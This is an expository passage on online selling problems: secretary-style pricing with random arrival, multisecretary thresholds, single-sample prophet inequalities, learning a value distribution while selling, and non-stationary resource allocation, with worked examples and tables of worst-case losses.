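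A falling price does much better. Each buyer arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and the price at time t is 1 − t. Suppose the highest value is x, and the first other buyer able to pay the price has value y and arrives at time s, which can't be before 1 − y. The seller gets x if the highest-value buyer arrives between 1 − x and s, so she misses him with probability at most 1 − (x − y). She loses x − y when she misses him, so her expected loss is at most (x − y)(1 − (x − y)), which is never more than 1/4.

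No price path fixed in advance can guarantee a loss below 1/4. If the path lets a buyer with value 1/2 buy during at most half of the time, it loses at least 1/4 when he is the only buyer. If it lets him buy during more than half of the time, it sells too early when many buyers have value 1/2 and one has value 1. Mahdian and colleagues reduce the loss to 0.190 by also requiring, as Li's rule does, that a buyer's value be the highest so far.

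| What the seller knows about values in [0, 1] | Smallest worst-case loss for one choice |
|---|---|
| Their common distribution | 0.111 |
| Only the range, with random order | Between 0.152 and 0.190 |
| Their different, independent distributions, in fixed order | 0.25 |
| The joint distribution of correlated values, in fixed order | 0.368 |
| Only the range, in fixed order | 0.368 |

A random order thus protects the seller better than full knowledge of the distributions does when an adversary sets the order.

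Kleinberg studied the problem with k seats in 2005. Besbes and colleagues point out that "multisecretary" now refers to both this problem and the one with a known distribution. Kleinberg's algorithm randomly splits the sequence into two parts of about equal length. It applies itself recursively to the first part to fill up to half of the seats, using the secretary rule when the problem has only one seat. It then sets the threshold for the second part at the (k/2)-th highest value in the first.

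For k = 100, the price is the 50th highest value in the first part. About 50 later buyers can pay it, with a standard deviation of about ten if there are many buyers, so demand at that price is typically off by about √k seats. The first part is itself treated as a problem with 50 seats, whose first part is a problem with 25, and so on. The error shrinks by a factor of √2 at each level, so the errors add up to a constant multiple of √k.

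The two inputs described earlier show that this order is the best possible. In one, the seller should accept all 20 buyers worth 1/2, and in the other she should reject them all. Mahdian and colleagues use Yao's principle to consider only deterministic policies on these inputs, and their bound holds even if the seller sees the whole first half before she answers anyone in it.

### When one past observation is enough

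When buyers arrive in a fixed order with different distributions, a seller with one seat can still guarantee half the expected hindsight optimum by taking one past observation from each distribution and setting her price at the highest. This is surprising because one observation gives very little information about a distribution.

Suppose we know the two numbers drawn for each buyer, but not which is the past observation and which is his current value. Either assignment is equally likely. Let the first buyer's numbers be 10 and 3, and the second's 8 and 1.

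| Current values | Price | Seller earns | Prophet earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 3 | At least 8 | 10 |
| 10 and 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 and 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The seller averages at least 4.5 and the prophet 7.75. In general, sort all the numbers as w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … and let m be the first position at which some buyer appears for the second time. Above m, each number is a current value or a past observation with equal probability, independently of the others. The prophet's average is

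w₁/2 + w₂/4 + … + w₍ₘ₋₁₎/2^(m−1) + wₘ/2^(m−1).

The seller earns at least w_j if the top j numbers are current values and the next is a past observation. Adding up these cases shows that twice her average exceeds the prophet's by at least (w₍ₘ₋₁₎ − wₘ)/2^(m−1), which is never negative. Since this is true for every set of numbers, her overall average is at least half the prophet's.

More data can weaken the seller's guarantee. Ezra (2024), in *Prophet Inequality from Samples*, proved that she can no longer guarantee one half of the hindsight optimum when she receives a larger set of observations without knowing which distribution each came from. If she knew, she could discard the surplus and keep the guarantee. Without that knowledge, the best rule that uses the observation of some fixed rank as the price guarantees 0.433.

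The result for one observation extends beyond a single seat. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities via Greedy-Ordered Selection* (2021) describes earlier work showing that, for some combinatorial problems, one observation per distribution gives the same guarantees as full knowledge, up to constant factors. The past observations replace the opening phase in which a secretary policy would accept nothing.

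For some fairness objectives, however, no finite number of observations is enough. Dütting and colleagues show this for their objective on expected utilities when α is above 1, which puts more weight on the worst-off. Full knowledge of the distributions guarantees one half, while any finite number of observations guarantees only the 1/n of an equal split. Suppose n people almost always have value 1, and all but one of them also have a tiny chance of an enormous value. Those rare values are enough to give the others a high expected utility, so the rest of the time nearly the whole budget should go to the one person without such a chance. But the observations will almost certainly all be 1, which makes it impossible to identify that person from them.

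### Learning with many seats

With many seats and a fixed distribution, the seller can learn the distribution from buyers while selling to them, and her early mistakes cost little revenue. Bray's logarithmic rate therefore also holds for a seller who doesn't know the distribution at the start.

A rough calculation for uniform values and n/2 seats shows why. With t buyers left, a seller who knows the distribution loses about 1/(8t) per decision because future values are random. A seller who has to estimate her threshold from the i buyers seen so far makes an additional squared error of about 1/(4i), so she loses about 1/(8i) more. The first loss is concentrated at the end of the sequence and the second at the beginning, and each adds up to about log(n)/8. Learning thus roughly doubles her regret, from about 1 to about 2 for 10,000 buyers, but the regret still grows in proportion to log(n).

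With finitely many types, having to learn the distribution need not add more than a constant to the regret. If the values 3, 2 and 1 are equally likely and there are n/2 seats, the seller can correct early mistakes about the 2s, as before. She would reject 3s or accept 1s only if she badly misjudged their frequencies, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of buyers she has seen. The methods of Li, Wang and Zhang and of Li and Zhang, described in the previous section, achieve bounded regret without knowing the distribution in advance.

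These results are consistent with the 1/e barrier. In that setting, the seller has one seat, and the adversary can choose a distribution whose top value is far larger than the rest and almost never appears. If we rescale the values so that the top one is 1, the prophet's expected value is only about 1/n. The seller can lose most of that value and still have regret below roughly 1/n.

### Distributions that change over time

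Learning from current buyers is less useful when later buyers are different. *Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation* (2026) studies a seller who has one past observation for each of T periods. The mix of request types may change arbitrarily from period to period, but the distribution of rewards within each type stays the same. If the observations include rewards, a policy with thresholds fixed in advance has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with any number of resources. Even a seller who knows all the distributions may have regret of order √T, as the example with sure ones followed by coin tosses showed. Not knowing them therefore increases the worst-case regret by at most logarithmic factors.

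However, regret can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence if the observations reveal only the types of past requests. Suppose a seller has k seats. First come k buyers of a familiar type worth 1, then k buyers of a new type who are either all worth 2 or all worth 0. She knows from past data that the new type is coming, but not what it pays. If she accepts a of the first buyers, she loses a when the new type is worth 2 and k − a when it is worth 0. With even odds, she loses k/2 on average whatever she does. By Yao's principle, every policy therefore loses at least k/2 in one of the two cases, and k is half the length of the sequence.

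This can't happen if every type has at least some minimum probability of arriving in each period, because the seller then starts learning the rewards of all types immediately. Requests of every type also keep coming, so she can correct earlier choices. Under this condition, the paper's adaptive policy, which re-solves the fluid plan and rounds its acceptance probabilities, has regret of order (log T)³. But ignoring constants, (log T)³ drops below √T only after about 25 million periods, so on shorter sequences the better rate doesn't by itself show that the adaptive policy loses less.
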